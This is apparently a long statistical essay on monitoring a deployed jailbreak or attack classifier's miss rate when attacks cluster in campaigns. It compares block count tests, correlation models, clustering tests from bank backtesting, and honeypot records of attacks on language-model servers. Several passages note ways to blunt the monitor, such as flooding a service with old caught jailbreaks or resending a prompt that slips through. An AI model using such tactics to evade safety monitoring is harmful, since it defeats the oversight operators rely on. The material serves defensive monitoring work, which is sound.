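With ρ = 1/21, a block of 50 cases estimates the average miss rate about as precisely as 15 independent cases would, and a block of 200 about as precisely as 19. Increasing the block size can never raise this number above 21, because all the cases in a block share one draw of the miss rate, so the operator needs more blocks to get a more precise estimate. In the Markov chain with φ = 0.5, 200 cases are equivalent to about 67 independent ones, and doubling the block size roughly doubles that number.

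Near-copies can also hide a rise in the miss rate on other attacks. Suppose the classifier now misses 10% of most kinds of attack, but half of the cases in a block of 200 are copies of a well-known jailbreak that it always catches. The expected number of misses is 10, the same as in a normal block, and the chance of an alarm is 0.5%, compared with 63% without the copies. The test is working correctly, since the miss rate over all 200 cases is 5%. But an attacker with a new technique could make an alarm less likely by flooding the service with old attacks.

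### Detection during and between bursts

*Residual Observability and Attack Detectability in Encrypted OPC UA Traffic* (Ha, Beuster and colleagues, 2026) found that classifiers on industrial networks did better during bursts. The study tested detectors for attacks on OPC UA, a protocol that factory machines use to exchange data. The researchers recorded about 42 hours of encrypted traffic on a private 5G test network and divided it into five-second windows. They ran four kinds of attack at four levels of intensity, generally with shorter bursts and longer pauses at the lower levels. They labelled every window from the first burst to the last as an attack, including the pauses, because an attacker may keep connections open between bursts. They then trained four detectors and measured recall, the share of attack windows that a detector caught (one minus the miss rate).

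The clearest result came from an attack that opens secure connections to a server and holds them until the server runs out of connections. During bursts, median recall across the four detectors stayed close to 100% at all four intensity levels. Between bursts, it was much lower at every level except the most intense. Over all windows and levels, it was 69.3%, the lowest of the four kinds of attack.

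The published figures allow a rough estimate of recall between bursts. At the second level, bursts made up 54.8% of the attack windows and overall recall was 63.2%. If recall during bursts was 100%, the detectors caught only about 19% of the attack windows between bursts. The same calculation for the third level gives about 58%. On that assumption, the miss rate at the second level switched between almost zero and roughly 80% as bursts started and stopped. A block shorter than a burst or a pause would contain either almost no misses or a great many, and the overall miss rate would not describe either kind of block.

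The direction of the effect probably doesn't carry over to language-model classifiers. Ha and colleagues gave their detectors features such as packet rates and numbers of new connections, so a dense burst was itself evidence of an attack. A classifier that reads one prompt at a time can't see how dense a burst is. The labels also matter, because a pause in which the attacker does very little counts as a missed attack if the detector doesn't flag it. The study still shows that a single miss rate can average over two very different conditions, and that the misses may come in the quiet periods.

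### Records of real campaigns

Most of the available evidence on how strongly attacks on language-model services cluster comes from honeypots, which are decoy servers that record what visitors do to them. The security company GreyNoise runs honeypots that imitate Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own machines. GreyNoise's *Threat Actors Actively Targeting LLMs* reports that they recorded 91,403 attack sessions between October 2025 and January 2026. A single campaign accounted for 80,469 of them, or 88%. It began on December 28 and lasted 11 days, according to Security Boulevard's *Attackers Probing Popular LLMs Looking for Access to APIs* (2026). The newsletter article *First Publicly Confirmed Threat Actor Targeting AI Systems* quotes a GreyNoise post saying that the whole campaign came from two internet addresses. SecurityWeek's *LLMs in Attacker Crosshairs, Warns Threat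 Intel Firm* reports that a separate campaign, which tried to make servers connect to machines the attackers controlled, started in October and spiked over Christmas.

If each session had been a confirmed case, the 11-day campaign would have filled about 400 consecutive blocks of 200 cases. Treating those blocks as independent would be a serious mistake.

Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026), in *OllamaDrama*, found a similar concentration. Their four honeypots ran for 84 days from the end of June 2026 and recorded 290,887 requests from 2,793 addresses. The median address sent two or three requests to a given honeypot, but one sent up to 63,690, more than a fifth of the total. Prompts were also repeated. About 53,000 requests asked the supposed model to generate text, but they contained only 4,378 different prompts, each used 12 times on average. One miscellaneous group of 6,977 requests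 contained just 18. Many of the different prompts varied only by a random word or number. For example, 1,536 requests to reverse a string of letters counted as 1,531 different prompts, so an operator who looked only for exact duplicates would treat them as unrelated.

These records show that traffic from attackers can be heavily clustered and repetitive, but they provide little evidence about the correlation between misses. The large GreyNoise campaign was a search for servers that would give free access to commercial models. Nearly four-fifths of the requests to the other honeypots only asked for information such as the software version or the available models, and most of the prompts were greetings or arithmetic questions, such as 7 times 8, that test whether a model responds. There is no reason for a safety classifier to flag these requests. Elzer and colleagues counted only 19 requests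 for toxic content, such as instructions for making methamphetamine, among about 56,000 requests to the model. Those 19 contained nine different prompts, which suggests that real attacks may be repetitive too, but the sample is tiny. Neither project ran a classifier on the traffic.

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet and colleagues found that the website votes behind their jailbreak dataset favoured different templates at different times. Their simulated daily samples assume that half of the users pick templates by total votes and half by how fast the votes are growing. In these samples, a few templates dominate for a while and then give way to others. Popularity of this kind would produce both near-copies and changes in the mix. However, the votes measure interest in a template, and nobody knows how often people used it. The dataset also understates repetition in one respect, because the researchers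 removed duplicates from the prompts they collected on forums, which reduced 3,219 prompts to 2,674. Removing duplicates is sensible for training a detector, but those copies are what would disturb a block test.

### Simulations of count tests

There appears to be no published simulation of a block test on a classifier's confirmed misses under clustered attacks, or estimate of ρ for a deployed safety classifier. The closest work comes from industrial quality control. In *Stein EWMA Control Charts for Count Processes*, Weiß (2024) simulated a chart that tracks a moving average of defect counts, with a weight of 10% on the newest count. Each sample had 10 items and an average of 2 defects. The chart's limits gave an alarm every 370 samples on average when the counts were binomial, but every 90 when they were beta-binomial with the same mean and two-thirds more variance.

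The variance in this simulation corresponds to a within-block correlation of 0.074, which is higher than the 1/21 in the running example. The effect is still milder, mainly because samples of 10 contain few pairs. Weiß also simulated counts in which successive samples had a correlation of 0.5, as might happen when one campaign extends over several blocks. The chart's limits then had to be about 50% wider to keep an average of 370 samples between false alarms. Weiß treats extra variance as a production fault that the chart should detect, and so counts the alarm after 90 samples as a success, but it would be a nuisance to an operator who has promised only an average miss rate.

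The campaigns that Sandoval and Topcu simulated are closer to the subject, but their monitor uses estimates of the classifier's errors rather than counts of confirmed misses. Each campaign also grew slowly, from nothing to 30% of traffic over 19,000 items, so the experiment included no sudden bursts. The monitor detected all ten campaigns in every run. It also raised an alarm in 14 of 90 streams without a campaign (15.6%, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.8% to 24.7%). That interval assumes the streams were independent, but Sandoval and Topcu acknowledge that all 90 were variations on a single composed stream. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because correlated streams give less information than independent ones, just as 200 correlated cases give less than 200 independent cases.

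## Average rate or rate at every moment

A developer who promises a miss rate of at most 5% may mean that the classifier will miss no more than 5% of attacks over the long run, or that the rate will never rise above 5%, even for an afternoon. If attacks are independent draws from a fixed mix, the two promises are equivalent. When attacks come in bursts, the miss rate can exceed 5% during a burst even if the long-run average stays below it. Whether an alarm during such a burst is false depends on which promise the developer made.

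### Two null hypotheses

Number the cases in order of arrival, and let mᵢ be the probability that the classifier misses case i, given everything that happened before it. The every-moment null is

mᵢ ≤ p0 for every i

The average null is

(m₁ + m₂ + … + m_N) / N settles at or below p0 as N grows

If no mᵢ exceeds p0, their average can't either, so the every-moment null implies the average null. The reverse isn't true, because low values at some times can offset high values at others.

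Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, use the every-moment null for a deployed model whose data may change in unknown ways. Their null is that the expected loss at each step, given the past, is at most a chosen limit, and the alternative is that it exceeds the limit at one or more steps. This matches the null above when a miss has a loss of 1 and a catch has a loss of 0.

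Choe and Ramdas (2021) draw the same distinction in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, which compares forecasters of baseball games and of weather. They call the every-moment null "strong" and the average null "weak". Their weak null is slightly stricter than the average null here because it limits the running average after every step, so a bad start violates it even if later results make up for it.

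### A classifier that keeps only one promise

Suppose a classifier misses 2% of ordinary attacks, which make up 90% of cases, and 32% of attacks in campaigns, which make up the other 10%. The average miss rate is

0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 32% = 5%

The operator uses blocks of 50 with a threshold of 8, and each campaign is large enough to fill a block.

| | Ordinary blocks | Campaign blocks |
|---|---|---|
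| Share of all blocks | 90% | 10% |
| Expected misses | 1 | 16 |
| Chance of an alarm | about 1 in 150,000 | 99.7% |
| Is an alarm false under the average null? | yes | yes |
| Is an alarm false under the every-moment null? | yes | no |

About 10% of all blocks raise an alarm, compared with 0.3% if cases were independent with a 5% miss rate. At 100 confirmed cases a week, that is one alarm every five weeks instead of one every three years. Almost all of them come from campaigns. An operator who promised an average of 5% would have to call every one of these alarms false, and an operator who promised 5% at every moment would have to call nearly every one correct. (Campaigns don't usually line up with blocks so neatly. If a boundary splits a campaign of 50 cases in half, the chance that at least one of the two blocks raises an alarm is still 88%.)

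The alarms are a poor measure of the average miss rate. If the miss rate on ordinary attacks doubled to 4%, the average would rise to 6.8% and the developer would have broken the promise about the long-run average. But the share of blocks with an alarm would rise only from 9.97% to 10.04%.

The order of arrival matters as much as the two miss rates. If the campaign attacks were scattered at random among the ordinary ones, nobody could predict which kind came next, so each case would have a 5% chance of being missed whatever had come before it. Both null hypotheses would hold, and a block would have the usual 0.3% chance of an alarm.

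The chance of a miss "given the past" also depends on what the observer knows. An analyst who recognises a campaign knows that the next case in it has a 32% chance of being missed. An operator who sees only the verdicts has to infer that a campaign is under way, but can do so quickly. If one block in ten is a campaign, the chance of a miss is 5% for the first case in a block. It rises to 21% if the classifier misses that case and to 31% if it also misses the next. The every-moment null therefore fails even for someone who knows only which cases the classifier caught.

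### Why the threshold remains valid without independence

The binomial threshold assumes independent cases, but under the every-moment null it doesn't need them. If mᵢ ≤ p0 for each of the n cases in a block, then for every threshold k

P(k or more misses in the block) ≤ P(k or more misses in n independent cases with miss rate p0)

Statisticians say that the count is stochastically no larger than a binomial one. The usual proof is a coupling, which *Probabilistic Tools for the Analysis of Randomized Optimization Heuristics* (2018) describes as defining two unrelated random variables over the same probability space to make them easier to compare. Here the two variables are the number of misses in the block and a binomial count, and both come from the same random numbers:

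1. For each case, draw a random number Uᵢ between 0 and 1, independent of everything before it.
2. Go through the cases in order. Work out mᵢ from the simulated history so far, and record a miss if Uᵢ is below mᵢ. This happens with probability mᵢ, so the simulated block has the same distribution as the real one.
3. Put a mark against the case if Uᵢ is below p0. The marks are independent and each has probability p0, so their number follows the binomial distribution.
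4. Since mᵢ is never above p0, every miss also has a mark. The number of misses can't exceed the number of marks, so it is no more likely to reach k.

With a nominal rate of 5%, five cases might go like this:

| Case | Random number | Chance of a miss, given the past | Miss? | Mark? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 2% | no | no |
| 2 | 0.01 | 2% | yes | yes |
| 3 | 0.04 | 5% | yes | yes |
| 4 | 0.03 | 1% | no | yes |
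| 5 | 0.47 | 4% | no | no |

The chance of a miss may depend on earlier verdicts in any way at all, as long as it stays at or below 5%.

Mejía and Uribe-Zapata (2025), in *Probability Trees*, prove the same result for successes whose probability, given the past, is at least p. Counting catches as successes, with p = 1 − p0, gives the bound on misses. They needed the result for a problem in set theory. Their proof treats the random numbers as a point in an n-dimensional cube and divides the cube into one box for each possible sequence of outcomes. One inequality in the printed proof points the wrong way, but the argument is sound. Computer scientists use the result too. For example, *New Techniques and Tighter Bounds for Local Computation Algorithms* (2014) has a version for sums of dependent variables in general.

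Each block raises a false alarm with probability at most α, whatever happened in earlier blocks. The chance of at least one false alarm in m blocks is therefore at most 1 − (1 − α)^m, the same bound as for independent blocks.

This doesn't contradict the earlier examples in which dependence greatly increased the number of alarms. With identical copies, the Markov chain and the beta-binomial model, some cases have more than a 5% chance of being missed, given the past, so the null hypothesis that this chance is at most 5% at every moment is false.

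The average null offers no such protection. Suppose the classifier misses every case in one block out of twenty and catches every case in the other nineteen. The average is exactly 5%, but 5% of blocks reach any threshold the operator could choose, so no threshold can keep the false-alarm probability within 1%. For a given threshold, the most that the average null guarantees is that the long-run share of blocks with an alarm is at most

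n · p0 / k

If a block contains n · p0 misses on average and an alarm requires at least k, the chance of an alarm is at most n · p0 / k, by Markov's inequality. With the usual thresholds, this limit is 31% for blocks of 50, 42% for blocks of 100 and 53% for blocks of 200. To get a lower limit, an operator who promised only an average miss rate has to assume or measure something about how the rate varies.

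### Conditions on the count

The proof requires a fixed number of cases in each block, and the operator must choose where a block starts without looking at the verdicts. If an operator starts a new block of 50 whenever it notices a miss, the block is guaranteed to contain one miss, which raises the chance of reaching 8 misses from 0.3% to 1.1% at a true miss rate of 5%. The proof may also fail to apply to week-long blocks, because attackers may send more when their attacks succeed, making the number of cases depend on the verdicts. The operator can still raise an alarm before a block ends, once the number of misses reaches the threshold.

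The chance that reviewers label an attack must not depend on whether the classifier caught it. Auditing too few passed items makes the miss rate look too low, as in the 1% audit described earlier, but labeling too many misses relative to catches makes it look too high. Suppose reviewers audit a random 10% of all traffic and also label every miss that users report, and users report a random 10% of misses. Reviewers then label 19% of misses but only 10% of catches. A classifier with a true miss rate of 5% appears to miss 9.1%, and nearly half of its blocks of 200 raise a false alarm. Sampling by risk score can have a similar effect if items with high scores are also harder to catch.

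### What counts as a false alarm

The argument for the average null starts with the certificate, whose bound applies only to the average miss rate over the mix of attacks in the test. Jawad and colleagues calculate that bound by assuming that the test attacks are independent. Such a sample is exchangeable, meaning the order of the cases carries no information. Shuffling the test attacks would therefore leave the bound unchanged, even though the block counts in deployment depend on the order in which attacks arrive. A developer with only this evidence has no basis for promising that the miss rate will stay within the bound at every moment.

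Harm also adds up over time. At an average miss rate of 5%, a service that receives 10,000 attacks lets about 500 through, whether the attacks come steadily or in bursts. If each missed attack does the same damage, the total damage is the same in both cases.

A third argument is that almost no classifier could keep a low rate at every moment. In the mixture example, the developer would have to promise 32%. For a block of 50, the threshold would then be 25 misses, and the miss rate on ordinary attacks could rise from 2% to 20% without breaking the promise. The problem is worse if a classifier always gives the same prompt the same verdict, because an attacker who finds one prompt that gets through can send it again with a 100% chance of a miss. No limit below 100% would then hold at every moment. Counting exact copies as a single case would solve this, but an attacker can reword the prompt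 slightly.

Choe and Ramdas object to the strong null for a related reason. People rarely believe that one forecaster is better than another at every point, so evidence against this may not surprise them much. It shows only that the other forecaster was better at some point. Likewise, an operator who already knows that some campaigns get through at 32% learns little from a formal rejection of "never above 5%".

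That objection is weaker for a monitor than for a comparison of forecasters. The operator may not be surprised that campaigns get through, but it still needs to know when one is getting through. A long-run average reveals this very slowly. Suppose a classifier has missed 2% of its first 10,000 cases and then fails completely. The overall average would pass 5% only after 316 consecutive missed attacks. If the classifier instead missed 32% of a campaign of 50 attacks, the average would barely change.

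Responding to campaigns also does the most good. In the example, they make up 10% of the cases but 64% of the misses, and a single fix might stop most of those misses. The assumption that harm simply adds up can also fail. If one new jailbreak leads to serious damage within days, as Clymer and colleagues worried it could, a good average over the rest of the year would not undo that damage.

The every-moment null is the better choice for deciding whether to respond. The block test has a valid threshold under it, and an alarm during a campaign is correct in the sense that responders care about. But the alarm is not evidence that the certificate was wrong. An operator who reports that "the miss rate has risen above the certified 5%" is making a claim about the average, which one block can't support. False alarms can also be disruptive, and Timans and colleagues give the example of a factory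 that stops its production line. A sensible developer would therefore publish both an average and a higher ceiling for short periods, and test them separately. The developer would have to estimate the ceiling from attacks grouped by campaign, because a shuffled test set contains no information about it.

### The same question in banking

Bank supervisors have both kinds of test. A test of unconditional coverage checks whether losses exceed the bank's value-at-risk as often as they should overall. A test of conditional coverage also checks whether past information can predict when they will. *Spectral backtests of forecast distributions with application to risk management* (Gordy and McNeil, 2019) bases its conditional tests on the requirement that the expected deviation from the target, given the past, is zero every day. This is a two-sided version of the every-moment null, whereas the safety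 version allows the miss rate to be lower than promised.

Gordy and McNeil describe a study by O'Brien and Szerszen of forecasts by five large US banks from 2001 to 2014. In the calm years before and after the financial crisis, tests of unconditional coverage rejected all five banks' forecasts as too cautious. For 2007 to 2009, they rejected all five as not cautious enough, and the exceptions at four of the banks were not independent. Gordy and McNeil consider this consistent with models that ignored changes in market volatility. An average over the whole period would have combined these opposite errors and obscured the lack of caution during the crisis.

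Dimitriadis and Puke sort the common tests by how much past information each one uses. Kupiec's test and the Basel traffic-light rule use none. Christoffersen's test uses whether the previous day was an exception, and later tests use the last four days or the forecast itself. Many hypotheses therefore lie between the average null and the every-moment null, and a test can detect only the failures that the information it uses helps to predict. In Gordy and McNeil's setting, the supervisor sees how each day's result compared with the forecast, but not the bank's model behind the forecast. An outside auditor who receives only a classifier's verdicts is in a similar position.

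Clustering affects the result of an unconditional test. Dimitriadis and Puke call these tests insensitive to clustering, which is true in the sense that a count ignores the order of the exceptions. But Gordy and McNeil note that persistent positive correlation widens the distribution of the count, which gives an unconditional test some power to detect dependence. The same effect produces extra alarms in a block test. A supervisor looking for clustering may welcome these alarms, but they are false alarms if the bank promised only an average rate.

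### A robot that checks its own uncertainty

The choice between the two nulls also arises in *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, April 2026), a paper about systems that state how uncertain they are. If a system gives 90% intervals, about 90% of outcomes should fall inside them. The paper's simplest check counts the outcomes inside the intervals and compares the count with a binomial distribution, as a block test does with catches. Valentin warns that a system can pass such a check on average while its intervals are too narrow when it reports low uncertainty and too wide when it reports high uncertainty. One remedy is to group the forecasts by reported uncertainty and test each group separately, though each test then has fewer samples. A classifier's operator could similarly test each kind of attack separately.

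In one experiment, a simulated robot estimates its position from noisy distance measurements. The software doesn't account for the robot's slow drift, so its estimates become overconfident. At each of 500 steps, the monitor picks a random direction and checks whether the robot's true position along it falls inside a 90% interval. Consecutive estimates share most of their information, so Valentin concludes that a binomial test would rest on a "strictly violated assumption". The monitor instead uses a test martingale, a running measure of evidence that the operator can check after every step. This test requires the interval to have a 90% chance of containing the true position at each step, given the past, which is a stronger condition than 90% on average, as the paper notes.

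The monitor raised an alarm in none of the 20 runs at half the baseline drift, 3 of 20 at the baseline and 9 of 20 at double the baseline. In the runs with alarms, the median time to the alarm fell from about 330 steps at the baseline to 143 at double the baseline. These results suggest that the monitor responds to larger errors, although it missed 11 of the 20 runs with the most drift.

The stated reason for abandoning the binomial test is only partly right. If every step has exactly a 90% chance of success whatever happened before, the steps are independent, and the number of failures in 500 steps follows the binomial distribution exactly, however much information the estimates share. If the chance of success is at least 90% given the past, the coupling proof gives the same limit on false alarms. A test at the 5% level could raise an alarm at 62 failures. Dependence would invalidate this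 threshold only if the promise were 90% on average. Valentin had already solved the problem of dependence by adopting the stronger null, and the sequential test's benefit is that it can raise an alarm at any step instead of waiting for the 500th.

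## Testing for clustering and adjusting the threshold

An operator who promises a miss rate of at most 5% at every moment can keep the binomial threshold however the attacks arrive. If the operator promises only an average of 5%, they need to know how strongly misses cluster, because clustering can cause many false alarms even when the average is within the promised rate. Tests for clustering use the same confirmed cases as the block test but examine the order of the misses or how much the miss counts vary from block to block.

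### Misses in a row

The best-known test comes from work on financial forecasts. Christoffersen (1998), in *Evaluating Interval Forecasts*, objected that most evaluations checked only the overall share of failures, and built a framework that also covers their dependence on the past. For a classifier, the test asks whether a miss is more likely straight after another miss. The operator goes through the cases in order and counts four kinds of neighbouring pair: n00 (a catch, then a catch), n01 (a catch, then a miss), n10 (a miss, then a catch) and n11 (two misses). These counts give three miss rates:

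- after a catch, π01 = n01 / (n00 + n01)
- after a miss, π11 = n11 / (n10 + n11)
- over all pairs, π = (n01 + n11) / (n00 + n01 + n10 + n11)

The likelihood ratio compares a model with two separate rates to a model with one:

LR = 2 · [ n00 ln(1 − π01) + n01 ln π01 + n10 ln(1 − π11) + n11 ln π11 − (n00 + n10) ln(1 − π) − (n01 + n11) ln π ]

If the cases are independent, LR exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time in large samples.

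Suppose that in a block of 100 the classifier misses cases 31, 32, 33, 70 and 71. Five misses is exactly the expected number, so the block test finds nothing unusual. The 99 neighbouring pairs look like this:

| | Next case caught | Next case missed | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a catch | 92 | 2 | 2.1% |
| After a miss | 2 | 3 | 60% |

LR is 13.5, which is strong evidence of clustering. An exact calculation supports this, because if five misses fell at random among 100 cases, three or more neighbouring pairs of misses would occur in only about one in 4,100 blocks.

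Adding Kupiec's statistic for the total count to the independence statistic gives a joint test of the rate and of independence, with a critical value of 5.99. Supervisors have reason to care about both. Campbell argues that four exceptions in a row may be a worse sign than eight spread evenly over time, although only the eight would raise a bank's capital requirement.

### Clusters with gaps

Suppose instead that the misses are cases 31, 33, 35, 70 and 72. They are almost as tightly clustered, but no two are adjacent, and LR falls to 0.5. This pattern is likely on a busy service, where other users' attacks arrive between a campaign's attacks.

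Pajhede (2015), in *Backtesting Value-at-Risk*, extends the test to cover such gaps. The extended test checks whether any of the previous k cases was a miss, rather than just the last one. With k = 5, the test leaves out the first five cases, which lack a full history. Of the other 95 cases, 16 have a miss among the previous five. The classifier missed 3 of those 16 (19%) and 2 of the remaining 79 (2.5%). LR is now 5.1, above the critical value.

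The operator has to choose k in advance. If k is too small, the test can't detect clustering with wider gaps between misses. If it is too large, nearly every case has a recent miss, leaving few cases without one for comparison. Pajhede suggests 5, 10 or 20 trading days for banks, to match a week, two weeks or a month. A more flexible version estimates a separate miss rate for each distance from the last miss, but has more parameters. Pajhede also found that the large-sample critical values can be inaccurate, and recommends simulating the statistic under independence. An operator can do this by shuffling the observed verdicts many times and recalculating LR each time. Shuffling keeps the number of misses fixed and requires no assumption about the true miss rate.

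Campbell describes another test, which examines the time between exceptions. At a miss rate of 5%, independent misses are 20 cases apart on average, and the length of one gap does not help predict the next. Gordy and McNeil describe regressions of whether an exception occurs each day on the outcomes of several earlier days and on the forecast. A classifier's operator could add the language of the prompt or the age of the account to such a regression, to look for clustering that the verdicts alone would not reveal.

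None of these tests works well if the miss rate is raised but steady throughout a block. In the beta-binomial model, each block draws its own miss rate and the cases within it are independent given that rate, so their order contains no evidence of clustering. Joining many blocks into one sequence can reveal the clustering, but it takes a lot of data. If the correlation between neighbouring cases is 1/21, Christoffersen's test needs about 3,500 cases for an 80% chance of detecting the clustering.

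### Comparing counts between blocks

Clustering of that kind is much easier to find in the block counts. For m blocks of n cases with counts x₁ to x_m, an average count of x̄ and an overall miss rate of p̂ = x̄/n, the dispersion statistic is

D = Σ (xⱼ − x̄)² / [n p̂(1 − p̂)]

If the cases are independent, D approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom, so its average is m − 1. Dividing D by m − 1 gives an estimate of the variance factor.

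The four blocks in the earliest example contained 4, 7, 5 and 11 misses. Their average is 6.75, the squared deviations add up to 28.75, and the binomial variance is 6.29, so D is 4.6, below the 5% critical value of 7.8. The estimated variance factor is 1.5, but with only four blocks this could easily be chance. If the miss rate varies as in the Beta(1, 19) example, ten blocks of 200 give an average D of about 94, against a critical value of 16.9. With the milder variation of the Beta(5, 95) example, ten blocks give a significant result only about three times in four. Filling ten blocks takes 20 weeks at 100 cases a week.

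*Control Charts for Poisson Counts based on the Stein-Chen Identity* (2023) applies the same idea to particle counts from an industrial process, using the Poisson variance instead of the binomial variance. The test rejected the Poisson model with a p-value of about 4 in a billion. The average count had changed only mildly, so a moving-average chart reacted slowly.

The dispersion test ignores the order of the blocks, so three bad blocks in a row give the same D as three spread over a year. It also can't distinguish bursts from a lasting rise in the miss rate. If five blocks of 100 have a miss rate of 5% and the next five have a rate of 10%, D averages about 18, which is above the critical value for ten blocks even though there are no bursts. The operator should plot the counts in order before interpreting a high D.

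### Varying the size of the blocks

Testing with a single block size doesn't show how long the clusters last. *Tile test for back-testing risk evaluation* (Zumbach, 2020) repeats the comparison at many scales. The test plots each day's result on a chart with time on one axis and the forecast probability of a result that low on the other. If the forecasts are correct, the points should be spread evenly. Zumbach divides the chart into rectangular tiles, using eight probability bands and anywhere from one to many time intervals, and measures how much the number of points varies between tiles. The same calculation on 500 simulated samples shows how much variation to expect by chance.

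Long tiles mainly test whether the forecasts are right overall, while short tiles mainly test whether they keep up with changing conditions. Zumbach illustrates the difference with shares in the Swiss bank UBS. A widely used method that bases its forecasts on the last two years of returns can be wrong for years at a time and still look correct over a long enough sample.

A classifier has only two outcomes, so the operator needs to divide only the time axis. The variance factor at each block size indicates how far the correlation extends. The table gives expected values for two kinds of clustering from the earlier examples. In one, the miss rate comes from a Beta(1, 19) distribution and changes every 200 cases. In the other, the correlation between neighbouring cases is 0.5 and halves with each further case.

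| Block size | Variance factor, miss rate changes every 200 cases | Variance factor, correlation halves with each case |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| 50 | 3.3 | 2.9 |
| 200 | 10.5 | 3.0 |
| 800 | 10.5 | 3.0 |

The factor stops growing once the blocks are as long as the clusters. An operator who tested only blocks of 50 would find similar factors in both columns and could not tell that larger blocks would be much worse in one of them.

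The method needs a long history, since ten blocks of 800 cases take about a year and a half to collect at 100 cases a week. Testing several block sizes also makes a significant result more likely by chance, which the operator can correct for by simulating the smallest p-value across all the sizes. A high variance factor at any size doesn't show why misses cluster, so someone still has to read the missed attacks.

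### What a safe threshold costs

Once the operator has an estimate F of the variance factor for blocks of n cases, it can fit a beta-binomial distribution with the promised average:

ρ = (F − 1)/(n − 1)

a + b = 1/ρ − 1

a = p0 · (a + b)

For blocks of 200 with F = 10.5, ρ is about 1/21, so a + b = 20, a = 1 and b = 19. The new threshold is the smallest count that has at most a 1% chance of being reached or exceeded under this distribution. That count is 46, as given earlier, because the chance for 45 is 1.02%.

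If the average miss rate doubles and the correlation stays the same, the distribution becomes Beta(2, 18), which gives the powers in the last column:

| Block size | Threshold, independent cases | Power at 10%, independent cases | Threshold, clustered cases | Power at an average of 10%, clustered cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8 | 12% | 13 | 5.0% |
| 100 | 12 | 30% | 24 | 5.3% |
| 200 | 19 | 63% | 46 | 5.5% |

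The correction restores the intended false-alarm probability but makes the test nearly useless for detecting a doubling of the miss rate. At 100 cases a week, blocks of 200 would take an average of 36 weeks to raise an alarm. Larger blocks help a lot when cases are independent, but they bring almost no benefit here.

### Effective sample size

The reason is that a larger block gives a more precise estimate of that block's own miss rate, but the operator wants to know the long-run average. Dividing the variance of the count by n² gives the variance of the observed miss rate, which splits into two parts:

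Var(X/n) = p(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n = ρ p(1 − p) + (1 − ρ) p(1 − p)/n

The term with n in the denominator is the chance variation within a block, and it shrinks as the block grows. The other term, ρp(1 − p), is the variance of the miss rate between blocks, and making a block larger does not reduce it.

With n_eff independent cases, the variance would be p(1 − p)/n_eff. Setting the two variances equal gives the effective sample size:

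n_eff = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

As n grows, this approaches 1/ρ, so the ceiling is 21 cases. A block of 2,000 counts as only 20.8 independent cases. Statisticians call the factor 1 + (n − 1)ρ the design effect. *A time-adjusted control chart for monitoring surgical outcome variations* calculates it for hospitals from the correlation between patients in the same hospital, estimated on a separate training set.

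The ceiling exists because every pair of cases in the block has the same correlation, however far apart they are. If correlation fades with distance, a new case at the end of a long block is nearly independent of the cases at the beginning and adds information of its own. In the Markov chain, where neighbours have a correlation of φ, a case's correlations with all later cases add up to at most φ/(1 − φ), however long the block is. The effective sample size of a long block is about

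n(1 − φ)/(1 + φ)

which keeps growing in proportion to n. A correlation that fades more slowly, so that the sum has no limit, makes the effective sample size grow more slowly than n, but there is still no ceiling as long as the average correlation over all pairs approaches zero.

An operator can get past the ceiling by combining blocks. By the normal formula, detecting a doubling with 90% power at the 1% level takes about 318 independent cases. With a variance factor of 10.5, that becomes roughly 3,300 cases, or 17 blocks of 200, provided that each block draws its miss rate independently. At 100 cases a week, collecting them would take about eight months. This is far too slow for the one-month deadline in Clymer and colleagues' safety case, and no choice of threshold can fix it, because a month of data contains too little information.

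### Laney's chart and other variance factors

Many hospitals and factories use a simpler correction, which widens the limits by the square root of the variance factor and doesn't fit a distribution. *Using the Laney p' Control Chart for Monitoring COVID-19 Cases in Jordan* sets out the version by Laney, who warned that ordinary limits are too narrow when samples are very large. The method has three steps:

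1. Express each block's miss rate as a number of binomial standard deviations above or below the average.
2. Average the absolute differences between successive blocks on this scale, and divide by 1.128. The result, σ_z, is about 1 if the counts are binomial.
3. Set the upper limit at the average miss rate plus 3σ_z binomial standard deviations.

In the example with 4, 7, 5 and 11 misses, the average is 6.75 and the binomial standard deviation is 2.51. Successive counts differ by 3, 2 and 6, which gives a σ_z of 1.30. The limit rises from 14.3 misses to 16.5. (Four blocks are too few for a real chart.)

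When all blocks are the same size, the binomial standard deviation cancels out, and the limit depends only on the average count and the average difference between neighbouring counts. This is why *The I′-chart* can get the same limits from a chart designed for individual measurements that makes no binomial assumption.

*Closing the Fluid Gap*, a study of intravenous fluid prescriptions in three hospitals, followed the usual procedure. It first compared the observed variation with the binomial variation. The ratio was above its 95% upper limit at every hospital, so the study switched to Laney's chart to avoid false alarms.

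Laney's method estimates variance from the differences between neighbouring blocks, so a lasting rise in the miss rate widens the limits only slightly and is easier to detect than with the ordinary variance. If the miss rate doubles halfway through ten blocks of 100 and stays there, the variance across all ten is about twice the binomial value. The variance implied by Laney's differences is only about 15% above the binomial value, because just one of the nine differences spans the change. The same property causes false alarms if a campaign lasts for several blocks. Those blocks have similar counts, so the differences stay small and the limits stay narrow while the counts drift far from the average.

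The three-standard-deviation rule is also meant for roughly normal distributions, but clustered misses are heavily skewed. In the Beta(1, 19) model, blocks of 200 have an average of 10 misses and a standard deviation of 10, so the chart would raise an alarm at 40. The chance of 40 or more misses in this model is 1.8%, about 13 times the 0.13% for a normal distribution. The beta-binomial threshold is better here, although it too depends on choosing the right distribution.

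### Resampling and counting campaigns once

An operator with a long record can avoid choosing a distribution by resampling the record. The operator cuts the sequence of verdicts into stretches longer than a typical burst, draws stretches at random with replacement, joins them, and counts the misses in blocks of the new sequence. The threshold is the count that only 1% of these blocks reach. Drawing single cases would break up the bursts and reproduce the binomial threshold. Leong applies the same principle when estimating what determines a monitor's detection delay, by resampling all the results from one random seed together.

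Real records are short. A year at 100 cases a week contains only 26 blocks of 200, so there is a 23% chance that at least one falls in the top 1% of the true distribution. If the operator sets the threshold just above the year's highest count, later blocks will still reach it about 4% of the time on average. Resampling can rearrange the recorded campaigns but can't produce any larger than those recorded.

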